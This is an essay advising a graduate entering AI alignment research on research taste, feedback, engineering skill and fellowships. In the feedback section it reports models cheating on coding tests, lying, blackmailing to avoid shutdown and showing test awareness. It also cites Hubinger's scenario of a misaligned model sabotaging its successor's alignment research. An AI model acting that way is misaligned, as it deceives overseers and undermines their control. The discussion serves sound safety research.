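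A more serious objection is that the researchers had little time. They spent 90 minutes scoring 15 proposals and another 60 minutes discussing them, or about ten minutes per proposal. Someone about to spend four months on a project would think about it for longer. In Baig and colleagues' analysis of the discussions, about a third of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing or didn't know about earlier work, and more time could resolve many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and settling these might take an experiment. In 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and more time or an experiment would not necessarily make them agree.

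Even perfect agreement would not show that the researchers were right. Suppose each of two researchers picks the better proposal with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which is 77% when p is about 0.87. But it is also 77% when p is about 0.13, so two researchers who usually pick the worse proposal would agree just as often. Their mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, because safety researchers read many of the same papers. If they all overestimate how well a technique will work on future models, they could agree every time and be wrong every time. Baig and colleagues use human judgment as the standard because they have no better one for these questions.

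Researchers seem to agree more when the question is narrower. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked only at whether a planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. They took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, removed the results, and used the original reviewers' scores to class each plan as sound or unsound. Twelve researchers then judged 327 of these plans. The study's figures imply that their verdicts matched the reviewers' on about 260, or 80%, compared with about 56% expected by chance.

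This figure also comes from relatively clear cases, because Ho and colleagues left out papers with middling scores or much disagreement among reviewers. The researchers were stricter than the reviewers and rejected about 50 of the 119 plans that the reviewers had considered sound. Perhaps good results had made the reviewers more forgiving.

The 12 AI models that Ho and colleagues tested approved an average of 74% of the unsound plans. When told to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the unsound plans, but also only 36% of the sound ones. If the graduate asks a model whether her plan is sound, the answer may depend mostly on how she words the question.

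### Predictions checked against results

Some questions about research ideas have ground truth. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) uses pairs of published methods with the same goal, such as getting past a model's refusals. The correct answer in each pair is the method that won on more benchmarks.

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers who worked on language models and had published an average of 19 papers each. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds predicted the winner of each of 45 pairs. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). When Wen and colleagues counted only the most accurate researcher on each topic, whom they identified afterwards from the same answers, accuracy was still only 60.0%.

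On average, a researcher's prediction matched the majority's 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would each match their majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps decide the majority. The researchers agreed only a little more often than coin tossers would, which is weak evidence of shared expertise, and their predictions were no more accurate than chance.

With only 45 pairs, the 95% interval for the majority's accuracy runs from about 35% to 63%, so the experts may have had some skill. Wen and colleagues also chose difficult pairs, and the experts spent only nine minutes on each. But the result gives little support to the idea that experienced researchers can quickly tell which method will work.

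GPT-4.1 did better after Wen and colleagues trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching older papers. It got 64.4% of the 45 pairs right, and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Before the training, its accuracy was close to chance even with the search tool. So at least for this kind of question, a learner with enough examples can pick up signs of which method will win. A researcher who finished three projects a year would need 2,000 years to see 6,000 outcomes of her own. Background knowledge matters too, since an older model, GPT-3.5, improved much less after training on the same pairs.

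Winning on benchmarks is only a proxy for whether an idea was worthwhile. Researchers usually choose the benchmarks for their own papers and run the competing methods themselves, and they may put more effort into their own method. A method can also keep improving on a popular measure without becoming much more useful, as happened with sparse autoencoders. A researcher could become very good at predicting benchmark results and still choose questions that don't matter.

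In practice, researchers can also adjust their plans as results come in. Dane Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) measured this part of taste with eight open-ended AI research tasks. The person or model under test chooses the experiments, and the same AI coder runs them for everyone, so programming skill should make little difference. Taste is measured by how much computing someone needs to reach a given score. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing and a colleague needs ten to reach the same score, the colleague is rated as having twice the taste.

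Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the average expert attempt. The test covers choosing experiments after the problem is chosen. AI models therefore already do well at a part of research taste that gives fairly quick feedback. This gives the graduate some reason to value practice at choosing problems, although she will learn that more slowly.

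### Learning from a mentor's judgment

Olah's exercises are meant to give researchers much more feedback than their own projects can, though of lower quality. In the first, a researcher lists her ideas, asks a mentor she respects to rate each one from 1 to 10, and discusses the ones they disagree about. Nanda suggests predicting the mentor's answer first. Before the graduate asks her mentor which of two experiments to run, she can write down which one she expects him to choose and why. If she is wrong, she asks for his reasons and paraphrases them until he agrees she has understood.

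This shortens the delay from months to minutes, and it can help even if the mentor's taste is mediocre. Suppose he correctly predicts whether an idea will work in 60% of cases, and his mistakes are random. He would approve 52% of the ideas from the researcher with a 60% success rate (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) and 48% of the ideas from the one with a 40% success rate. Because the difference between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to four, he would have to rate about 390 ideas from each researcher to distinguish them as well as 15 finished projects each would. If he can rate ten ideas an hour, that would take 39 hours per researcher, whereas the projects would take five years.

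The exercise doesn't supply ground truth, and the calculation fails if the mentor's mistakes are systematic. For example, Wen and colleagues found that mathematical complexity often misled their experts into choosing ideas that didn't work. If the graduate's mentor has the same weakness, she will learn to overrate complicated ideas as she gets better at predicting his answers. He may not know about the weakness, because he also finds out whether an idea worked only a few times a year.

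She could ask him which of his past ideas failed and whether he had expected them to. She could also get ratings from someone who takes a different approach. Olah recommends looking for neighbouring groups of researchers with different taste and trying to state the strongest version of their view. This may expose a mistake that everyone around her shares, although it won't show which group is right.

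Some researchers think mentors do harm. In a reply that Olah reproduces, Christian Szegedy writes that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began with ideas everybody dismissed. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

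### Keeping forecasts and reviewing projects

The graduate can get feedback from her results as well as from her mentor if she writes down what she expects before each experiment. She might give a 70% chance that her new lie detector will beat a simple one. With five forecasts a week, she would have about 250 a year. If she is well calibrated, roughly 61 to 79 out of 100 forecasts made at 70% should come true, so 50 would be a clear sign of overconfidence.

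Written forecasts give a researcher more results to learn from and prevent her from deciding afterwards that she knew the answer all along. But she makes them only about experiments she has chosen to run, so she is like a personnel manager who never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. She could occasionally run a quick version of an idea she had rejected. Olah also suggests watching for other people who try ideas she has had, because a researcher may have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one she tests. This gives her some of the missing results without running the experiments herself, though she will hear about more successes than failures.

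She also can't learn from forecasts why a project failed. The idea may have been bad, or her code may have had a bug. In a post-mortem, she spends an hour or so at the end of the project working out which decisions went wrong and what she would do differently. She can test some explanations, for instance by fixing the bug and rerunning the experiment.

Other explanations will be guesses, and people can learn the wrong lesson from a convincing one. Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on those of its own explanations that had led to correct predictions. Its accuracy was about 48%, compared with 77% when they trained it on the outcomes alone. They suspect that many of the explanations were unsound even though the predictions were right. People may be better than that model at learning from explanations, but the graduate would be wise to treat each lesson as a forecast about her next project.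 If she decides her last project failed because the dataset was too small, she can predict how much a larger dataset will help.

### Replaying past papers

Published papers give a researcher many more outcomes to learn from than her own projects do. She can read a paper's introduction and write down the experiment she would run, then read the methods and predict the results before looking at them. This takes an hour or two instead of months, and she can compare her prediction with a result that doesn't depend on her mentor's opinion.

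Failed ideas are less likely to be published, however. If 90 out of 100 papers report that the new method worked, she could be right 90% of the time by always predicting success. A better exercise would be to predict which of two established methods did better, or by how much. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a large set of such comparisons, built from public leaderboards to train small AI models, and she could take comparisons from leaderboards for her own practice. She should choose methods she hasn't heard of, since she may already know how the famous ones did. Practice on old papers also can't show her which lessons will hold for new models.

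None of this gives her much feedback on whether a question was important. Olah suggests reading the history of science to see why some researchers pursued important directions that others ignored. History covers the decades it can take for an idea's value to become clear. But books about it tend to feature the people who turned out to be right, so a reader may admire a scientist's stubbornness without learning how many equally stubborn scientists were wrong.

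Olah believes that exercises like these have helped him and occasionally people he has mentored, but he offers no test of them. A research fellowship could test the practice of writing down forecasts by asking a random half of its fellows to do it. At the end, all the fellows would predict the results of experiments that nobody had yet run, and the organizers could compare the two groups' accuracy.

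## Choosing problems because their feedback is good

Feedback on research ideas is scarce, so the graduate could choose problems that provide plenty of it. If she can test an idea in a week and a colleague needs six months, she will see about 250 results in five years and the colleague will see ten. But the problems with the fastest feedback may not be the most important, and alignment researchers disagree sharply about how much this should worry her.

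### The case for fast feedback

People who get frequent results improve faster and catch more of their mistakes. In a comment on Raymond Arnold's *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), an essay about training people to think better, one reader recommends learning to program before mathematics because programming gives faster and richer feedback. Feedback is richer when each result carries more information. For example, an error message with a line number is richer than a notice that the program failed.

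Fast feedback has also helped researchers fix problems in current models. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026) recalls getting nervous in 2025 because models trained heavily by reinforcement learning were cheating on coding tests, lying, and blackmailing people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. His team at Anthropic measured such behaviour with automated auditing, in which one AI agent tries to get a model to misbehave and another model judges the result. By this measure, the models Anthropic released in September and November 2025 were much better aligned than those it had released in May. Some fairly simple additions to the training data almost eliminated the type of misbehaviour that includes blackmail.

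Test awareness can inflate scores, so Leike and his colleagues also looked for its causes in Claude Opus 4.5 and removed a dataset that had contributed a lot to it. The final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike calls the auditing "very imperfect", and a team that uses a score to guide its work may improve the score more than the model. But he says other tests and users' impressions agreed with the audit results.

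In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. He doubts that solving alignment depends on finding one clever idea, and expects it to take many rounds of experiments.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso makes the most optimistic case, in a comment on Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. He adds that an aligned model can then help people align a slightly smarter successor. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he found this convincing enough to quit his job in AI safety, because he saw no point in more speculative work.

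### Searching under the streetlight

In an old joke, a drunk man looks for his keys under a streetlight, although he lost them in the park, because he can see better under the light. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) accuses most alignment researchers of doing the same. His argument has four main steps:

1. Researchers can easily show that they are producing something, but it is very hard to measure whether their work makes humanity safer.
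2. People who work on hard problems produce little, so they leave or lose their funding, while people who work on easier problems stay.
3. Even newcomers who are interested in a hard problem tend to avoid its hardest part.
4. The easier problems are unlikely to decide whether humanity survives.

The gap between output and impact is real, since no area of alignment research gives direct feedback on future systems.

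Wentworth illustrates the selection effect with two hypothetical newcomers. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on something easier, gets modest results and continues. Suppose 100 people start on each problem, and anyone who gets no results in a given year leaves. If half the people still on the hard problem and 90% of those still on the easy one get results each year, about 3 and 59 will remain after five years, so roughly 95% of the remaining researchers will be working on the easy problem.

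These numbers would be the same if the easy problem were more important, and Wentworth acknowledges that his selection model allows for this. The model therefore gives the graduate a reason not to judge an area by its popularity, but it does not show that popular areas are useless.

*What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI, several of them worried about safety, trained language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Raters preferred one of these models to a model with more than 100 times as many parameters. The work contributed to ChatGPT, which drew billions of dollars into AI development. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, thinks that someone who cared only about making AI more capable would have done much the same work. The ratings may help explain this, since people can prefer an answer because it is safer or just because it is more useful.

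How much this research contributed is disputed. Ngo reports that Paul Christiano, one of the researchers involved, thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect without the research. Ngo also grants that Christiano was right that progress would be gradual and that familiar methods could take AI a long way. Both predictions make it more plausible that researchers can learn about later systems from existing ones.

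The claim that people avoid the hardest part is harder to test. Wentworth imagines Carol, who wants to get a model to reveal what it knows even if someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. She briefly wonders how to do this without any reliable sensors, sees no way to begin, and returns to an easier version. Wentworth also mentions a workshop run by Arnold where people had to solve levels of a puzzle game on the first try. Participants apparently kept adding assumptions that made a level simpler, then insisting that the level was impossible without them.

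But puzzles are designed to have solutions, and a research problem may not have one. Simplifying a problem is also a normal way to start. Physics students, for example, begin by ignoring friction. Wentworth adds that people who avoid a problem will always find a rationalization, so researchers have no way to show that he is wrong about them. In a later review of his post, one critic dismissed this part as "armchair psychologizing". A fairer test would be to ask Carol to list her simplifying assumptions and check a year later whether she has tried to remove any.

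The argument depends most on the claim that the easier problems don't matter much. Wentworth mostly assumes this and links to other writing that argues for it. The same reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible, because people should consider how likely they are to succeed as well as how much success would matter.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the man in the joke dropped his keys under the light. He has a 90% chance of finding them if they are there, and a 5% chance if they are in the dark park.

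- Searching under the light succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%.
- Searching in the park succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.05 = 4%.

He should start under the light. If he finds nothing, the chance that the keys are there drops to 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%. A second search under the light would succeed about 2.2% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the park. So the right place to look depends on how many people have already searched under the light, and a field can have too many people searching there even if the first ones chose well.

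Alignment researchers can't do this calculation with any confidence, because they disagree about the probabilities and often can't tell whether a search has failed. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned away from sparse autoencoders after disappointing tests. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team describes a wider move from trying to reverse-engineer models to "measuring progress with empirical feedback on proxy tasks". A supporter could call this learning from a failed search, while Wentworth might call it a move to a brighter streetlight.

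### Can people learn to build better feedback?

Arnold shares Wentworth's worry that researchers drift towards machine learning problems with clear feedback and neglect harder ones. But he thinks people can learn to think better even about confusing problems with poor feedback if they practise inventing feedback loops.

He started with physics puzzles that need little formal physics. He would work on a puzzle until he was 95% sure of the answer, check it, and then think about how he could have solved it better. He also checked whether he was improving at the puzzles and, less precisely, at his job. He planned to replace the puzzles with exercises closer to real work, while looking for ways to get clearer feedback on the work itself.

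Arnold proposed an experiment to test whether such practice carries over. Over a few months, a large group would solve difficult problems from several very different fields in random order, predicting as they worked whether their current approach would succeed. If the training helps, people who get a problem late in the programme should do better on it than people who get it early. He also wanted a control group that did not take part. In 2023, after a couple of weeks of trials, he said it was too early to tell whether his approach worked.

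A reader objected in the comments that feedback loops suit engineering much better than early science. An engineer knows what she is trying to build and can measure how close she is, while early scientists often don't know what to ask. When Darwin boarded the *Beagle*, he assumed, like almost all naturalists, that species did not change. He tested some of his ideas, for instance by predicting rock formations before he reached them, but no test would have led him to ask whether species changed. The reader considers alignment an early science because researchers still lack precise, agreed definitions of basic concepts such as agency and deception. If they insist on measurable progress, they may settle on a definition too soon or avoid the questions that confuse them most.

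Arnold answered that his essay was mainly about training researchers, and that they should not choose research questions because the feedback is good. He agreed that physics puzzles were inadequate, and said he would consider the project a failure if it hadn't produced much better exercises within six months. He also wanted to give people a third option besides drifting towards easy feedback or exploring for years and hoping they had good research taste.

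Another commenter thought the focus on feedback was closer to what had gone wrong in alignment research than to what was missing. But he offered Michael Faraday as a counterexample to his own view. Faraday got excellent feedback from his pioneering experiments on electricity and was also very good at finding the next question.

Arnold's distinction between training and research answers part of the objection. But his puzzles supply the question, so they can't teach people to find one. An exercise closer to research might give trainees the raw observations from an obscure field that scientists have since worked out. The organizers could then compare the questions trainees ask with the ones that turned out to matter. Even then, trainees who did well might do no better than others in a field where nobody has the answers yet.

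### Are today's models informative about later ones?

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. Leike admits that his team is working "on easy mode" because people can still understand what the models produce. He hopes people will only need to build an AI that matches them at alignment research and can be trusted to do the rest. They could check its work because alignment research is their own field.

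Hubinger's reply to Garriga-Alonso describes how this could fail. If developers used a misaligned model to design its successor, it could sabotage the research and pass its own goals on to a more capable system, so it wouldn't need to seize power itself. Hubinger also expects each model to be further ahead of the one before, which would make supervision harder every time.

Another researcher questioned what "further ahead" means. Suppose each new model can complete tasks twice as long as the previous one, with limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The gap in hours grows from 1 to 2 to 4, but the ratio stays the same. On a rating scale like chess's, models could improve by 100 points each time, and each would score about 0.64 per game against its predecessor. Hubinger replied that he still finds the growth in task length informative, and pointed out that revenue from AI has also grown exponentially.

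None of these units measures how well one model can supervise the next. Researchers could measure that more directly by planting flaws in each new model and asking people to find them with the previous model's help, using the same amount of time and computing each time. If the success rate held up over several generations, Hubinger should worry less about the growing gap. If it fell steadily, Garriga-Alonso should be less confident that each model can help align the next. Garriga-Alonso concedes that researchers probably can't properly test how people supervise a model that knows more than they do until superhuman models exist.

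Rising alignment scores alone should not settle the dispute. Barak warns that if models start to scheme against their developers, it will be hard even to measure their alignment. Progress on tasks that people struggle to grade would be a better sign. Leike reports that his team made little progress on these tasks in 2025, despite spending a good part of its oversight research on them. AI models' weak results at judging research proposals suggest that such tasks remained hard later in 2026. If scores on measurable tasks keep rising while results on hard-to-grade tasks stay flat, Wentworth's case gets stronger.

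### Can measurable progress steer an early science?

Some researchers expect the biggest advances to come from new concepts whose uses nobody can foresee. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting, before they had invented their theories, how those theories would change the world. In the discussion of Ngo's retrospective, one researcher doubted that intelligence is simple enough for theories like those in physics. The reply was that physics also looked hopelessly complicated before Newton.

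However, Newton and Darwin are a selected sample. Much of the hope for new concepts in alignment rests on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would think and act. An early contributor to that area wrote in the same discussion that it has little to do with aligning the AIs companies are now developing, and that he simply loves doing it.

Theorists could make a much stronger case if they used one of their concepts to correctly predict something about a real model that experimenters did not expect. Supporters of measurable progress should lose confidence if scores keep improving on the tasks researchers chose but not on new ones. The history of sparse autoencoders is a warning to both sides, because researchers trusted a precise but misleading score for years and found the mistake through more realistic tests.

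### A quick test of a slow question

If the graduate spends five years only on problems with fast feedback, she may become very good at raising benchmark scores and still not know which scores matter. Avoiding such problems is also risky, because she could spend those years on a theory that a week's experiment would have refuted.

She can reduce both risks by choosing an important question first and then looking for the quickest result that could prove her wrong. For example, she might build a lie detector using today's models and test it, unchanged, on each new model, writing down beforehand how accurate she expects it to be. She would learn how well the detector works on more capable models, which she could not learn by improving it on the same model every day. The increases in ability would be small compared with the jump to superhuman systems, but a detector that failed on the next release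 would be a poor candidate for use on those systems.

She won't be able to think of a test for some questions. She could still work on such a question for a few months, as long as she decides beforehand what she should understand by the end and asks someone with a different approach to judge whether she understands it.

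## Whether to build machine learning engineering skill first

To test an important question quickly, someone has to build the test. If the graduate can't write the code for a lie detector, or can't tell whether the code she has is right, she won't learn much from the result. So she needs some engineering skill for almost any empirical work. People who advise newcomers disagree about how much she should have before starting research.

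### Three ways to start

The main argument for learning engineering first is that feedback is much faster and clearer for code than for the choice of research questions. Practice is therefore more likely to make the graduate a good engineer than a good judge of questions. Engineering skill would also remain useful if the graduate's chosen research direction didn't work out. When Nanda's team turned away from sparse autoencoders, its members could still train models and debug experiments.

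Employers test for machine learning engineering skill and pay well for it. 80,000 Hours reports two rough standards in its career guide. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to talk straight away to anyone who could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Both standards predate today's coding agents, so applicants would now have to show how much of the work was their own.

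Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the MATS fellowship, estimated in early 2026 that a junior software engineer at a leading AI company might earn around $350,000, and a research scientist at FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, perhaps $100,000 to $170,000. He gave these figures in an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

80,000 Hours recommends learning engineering on the job at a big technology company or a promising start-up or, for machine learning in particular, at a leading AI company. The graduate would earn money while she learned and would have other careers to fall back on. But 80,000 Hours warns that some of these jobs may do harm by making AI more capable. If she shares that worry, it is a reason against this plan.

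Nanda recommends almost the opposite order. He tells people new to interpretability to spend at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics. In that time the graduate would write a small language model from scratch and learn a few standard techniques well enough to code them herself. She would then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, without worrying about originality. After that she would take on more ambitious questions in sprints of one or two weeks, dropping the project at the end of each sprint unless it looked very promising.

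By starting this early, she would learn from her projects which skills she lacks. Someone who studies engineering for its own sake might instead spend months learning to train large models and then choose a problem that needs only small ones. She would also get much more practice at the skills that take longest to learn. By the end of her second year she could have finished more than 40 two-week sprints, while a friend who took an engineering job might not yet have chosen a research question of her own.

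Nanda designed this plan for interpretability, which he considers unusually easy to learn alone because experiments are quick and don't need much computing power. He also says most AI companies expect much stronger engineering skills than his plan would teach.

People who doubt that the field is asking the right questions have a reason to put off both engineering and research projects. Wentworth complained that researchers drift from the problems that matter to ones they can measure. If he is right, an engineer who joins an existing team or a newcomer who learns by extending published papers may just get better at running experiments on the wrong problem.

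On this view, the graduate should first study widely enough to see the problem in several ways. Economists, for example, study how to get people to act in someone else's interests when nobody can watch everything they do. Biologists study how evolution produced animals that want many things besides offspring. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can check certain properties of every program. She can't know beforehand which of these ideas will help, so she would learn several.

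80,000 Hours suggests a fairly quick way to try theory. She could read about one topic for 10 to 100 hours, then spend another 10 to 100 hours trying to come up with new ideas about it. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that did theoretical work, was open to hiring people with no research background. It looked for creativity, experience with proofs or algorithms, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and evidence that the applicant had thought a lot about alignment.

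The main risk of this plan is that she could read for two years without finding out whether her ideas are any good. Theory also has fewer jobs, so a mistake would be harder to recover from.

### Four kinds of engineering skill

People who argue about whether to learn engineering first often have different skills in mind. The graduate could learn at least four, which vary a lot in how long they take to learn and who needs them.

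The most widely useful skill is running small experiments, which researchers in interpretability, evaluations and oversight all do. This involves taking an existing model, changing one thing, measuring the effect and plotting it. A beginner can start after a few weeks of study and get results in minutes.

Large-scale training means spreading one job across many processors and keeping it running for days. It is hard to practise alone because mistakes are expensive. Renting 64 processors at $2 an hour each for three days would cost 64 × 72 × $2 = $9,216. According to The Cognitive Revolution, MATS budgets $12,000 of computing for each fellow, though most spend far less. One failed run of this size would use more than three quarters of that budget.

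Production engineers put safety methods into the systems that companies sell. MATS Research reports that they have to reduce one problem, such as harmful answers, without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Nobody can learn this work outside the leading AI companies. It requires senior engineering skill that usually takes years to develop, and the companies mostly fill these jobs from their own staff.

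The fourth skill is judging code that an AI system has written. Suppose the graduate asks a coding agent to test a lie detector whose true accuracy is 70%. By mistake, the agent's code puts 40% of the test examples into the training data as well, and the detector memorizes them. Its measured accuracy will be

0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 70% = 82%

If an engineer's training and test examples overlap, her code still runs without crashing and the result looks good. She will find the mistake only if she thinks to check for overlap. She therefore gets much worse feedback on catching such mistakes than on writing code that runs. As AI agents get better at fixing the errors that cause crashes, more of the errors left for her to find will be silent.

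The choice between Nanda's plan and the engineering-first plan depends largely on which job the graduate wants. If she wants to work on production systems, she has a good reason to spend years on engineering, because those skills take much longer than a month to learn. A month of basics is enough to start running small experiments, so she has no good reason to spend years on engineering if she wants to study small models.

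### What employers said they wanted

In early 2024, yams (an online name), Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people for MATS, including senior researchers, heads of organizations and funders. They sorted people who work on technical safety into three types.

| Type | What they do | How they usually develop |
|---|---|---|
| Iterators | Run many experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next | Prove themselves as engineers or scientists elsewhere, then learn by running experiments |
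| Connectors | Link theoretical arguments about AI to experiments, and start new lines of research | Read widely and argue with other researchers, often for a long time before they produce much |
| Amplifiers | Know enough to do research, but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating | Work in management and similar roles, in this field or another |

Employers of different kinds wanted different people.

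| Employer or funder | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Safety teams at the big companies had a long list of experiments to run and required very strong software engineering skills for almost every role, because newcomers can easily get lost in their large codebases. Most small organizations had grown up around one founder's ideas and didn't want another person with a vision. In a comment on the findings, one of the interviewers said that many people had asked for something like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers and one or two connectors.

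A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that these results understated the need for managers and research engineers. The team needed managers most at the time, and one of its main papers on sparse autoencoders would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without research engineers. One of the interviewers replied that research engineers were similar to iterators but had different technical requirements.

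When MATS Research interviewed 23 people in late 2025, employers still strongly preferred iterators. But most of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. The interviewees said that because senior staff had little time to mentor, employers relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from somebody they trusted, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications.

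These findings give some support to both of the more practical plans. The high standard in software favours engineering first. But a research mentor can give the kind of reference that safety teams trust, which a manager in a bank's software department can't. Some interviewees found three-month fellowships too short to tell who could work independently, so the graduate would benefit from staying with the same mentor for longer if she can.

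There is less support here for broad theory, though that may be partly because the method was to ask employers. One reader of the 2024 findings compared this to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. People with new research ideas often start organizations, which no existing employer would list as a vacancy. Iterators are also easier to recognize than connectors. A coding test or a list of papers reveals a lot about an iterator, while the interviewees thought it took weeks of conversation with several experts to identify a good connector.

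Selection effects may also explain some of the employers' impressions. Several thought that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise, but this may be true only of candidates who reach the final round, just as looks and talent can seem negatively correlated among successful actors.

Forecasts of future demand are even weaker evidence. In 2024 the interviewees' predictions conflicted. In 2025 most technical organizations expected demand to shift towards connectors, but a few months later Kidd, who had helped direct both rounds of interviews, predicted that amplifiers would be the most wanted within a year or two. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, the interviewer for the 2025 round said MATS had not formally checked. These forecasts are a poor reason for the graduate to spend years training to become whichever type is predicted to be scarce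 next.

### Competition for fellowships

A fellowship is a common way to find a research mentor, but places are hard to get. Kidd said that MATS accepted 4% or 5% of the people who began an application to its most recent programme, and about 7% of those who applied to particular mentors. He thought Anthropic's fellowship took about 2%. Research fellowships in AI safety were likely to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and many accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. By comparison, 80,000 Hours estimated that only about 300 people worldwide were doing technical work on existential risks from AI in 2022.

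Competition will probably get worse. Kidd estimated that MATS applications were growing by 40% to 70% a year and the field by about 25%. If applications grow by 50% a year and jobs by 25%, applicants per job will rise by about 73% in three years (1.2³ ≈ 1.73). Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports a much larger rise in MATS applications, roughly 20-fold over three years, perhaps because it covers a different period.

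If the graduate applied to ten programmes with a 3% chance at each, and the decisions were independent, she would have about a 26% chance of at least one place (1 − 0.97¹⁰). But the decisions are related because programmes look for similar things, so a strong applicant may get several offers and a weaker one none.

She isn't too young to try. The median MATS fellow is 27, but about 20% have no bachelor's degree, and only about 15% have a PhD. Kidd said that people who arrive with research experience do much better on average. That may be because the experience taught them something or because able people tend to get research experience early.

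Kidd said that about 80% of the 446 people who had completed MATS had gone on to permanent work in AI safety, a figure that includes some independent researchers with grants. This doesn't show how much the fellowship taught them, because many might have found such work anyway. yams and colleagues say that a ten-week programme has to rely heavily on selection, and that choosing applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" works better than training a fast learner from scratch.

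Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, recommends applying for a job or fellowship before spending years on preparation. In a 2026 interview, he said that some people had moved into the field within months by taking a short course, talking to people who worked there, finishing a project they could show and applying widely. He suggested that people who get no offers spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere. Applying early takes the graduate a few weeks, and she may learn that she already knows enough to start.

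### When AI writes the code

80,000 Hours used to advise many people to learn to code, but ten years later its article *How to get good at something useful* calls the question "much more ambiguous". AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the graduate has to ask what engineering skill will be worth after she has spent years acquiring it.

She has good reasons to expect writing code to become less valuable. A follow-up comment on the 2025 interviews said that AI companies still wanted iterators, but that AI would largely replace those skills within a few years. 80,000 Hours sees signs that companies are hiring fewer of the most junior software engineers, although employment of senior engineers and average pay have risen. PoliticsHome also reports that companies that used to hire many junior developers are now hiring fewer.

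Todd illustrates how quickly such a change could come. If AI can do 0.5% of a job this year and that share grows eightfold each year, it will do 4% next year and 32% the year after, and could do nearly all of the job a year later. If progress were anything like that fast, this year's job advertisements would be a poor basis for a five-year plan.

Other evidence suggests that the ability to check AI's work is becoming more valuable. Interviewees told MATS Research that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than junior ones. The senior engineers noticed badly designed code and told the AI how to fix it, while junior engineers often accepted whatever it produced, which someone later had to rewrite. Todd has heard from engineers who feel busier than before because each now manages about ten agents, which write code faster than the engineers can review it.

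Both things can happen at once. In a hypothetical research project, the hours might change like this:

| Task | Hours without agents | Hours with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 60 | 6 |
| Checking code and results | 20 | 40 |
| Choosing and interpreting experiments | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 66 |

A researcher who learned to write code twice as fast would save 30 hours without agents but only three with them. With agents, learning to check twice as fast would save her 20 hours.

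The evidence that senior engineers gain more from AI tools is thin. It consists of employers' impressions, mostly of product engineering, and researchers need different code, since an experiment that somebody will run twice doesn't have to be easy to maintain for ten years. Nanda noticed that the people he mentored had improved strikingly within about six months, and he attributed a good part of this to better AI models. Kidd thinks young people may even have an advantage, because the tools are so new that nobody has decades of experience with them. Perhaps beginners gain a lot on small, separate projects, while senior engineers gain more in large systems, where bad design causes trouble for years. That would fit both sets of impressions, but neither comes from a controlled comparison.

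The hiring figures are also hard to interpret. Technology companies had hired heavily towards the end of the pandemic, so some of the fall in junior hiring may be a correction. Making work cheaper can also increase demand for it. After cash machines arrived, the average American bank branch went from 21 clerks to 13. But this made branches much cheaper to run, so banks opened many more. The total number of clerks rose for about two decades, then fell when customers moved to online banking.

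Alignment teams might go through something similar. In 2024 they had far more experiments in mind than they could run, so if code becomes easier to write, they could run more experiments and hire more people to supervise them. But if agents become reliable at checking each other's work, demand for human checkers could fall too. Research taste may not be safe from AI either, since the best model in Sherburn's test already chose experiments more efficiently than the human experts.

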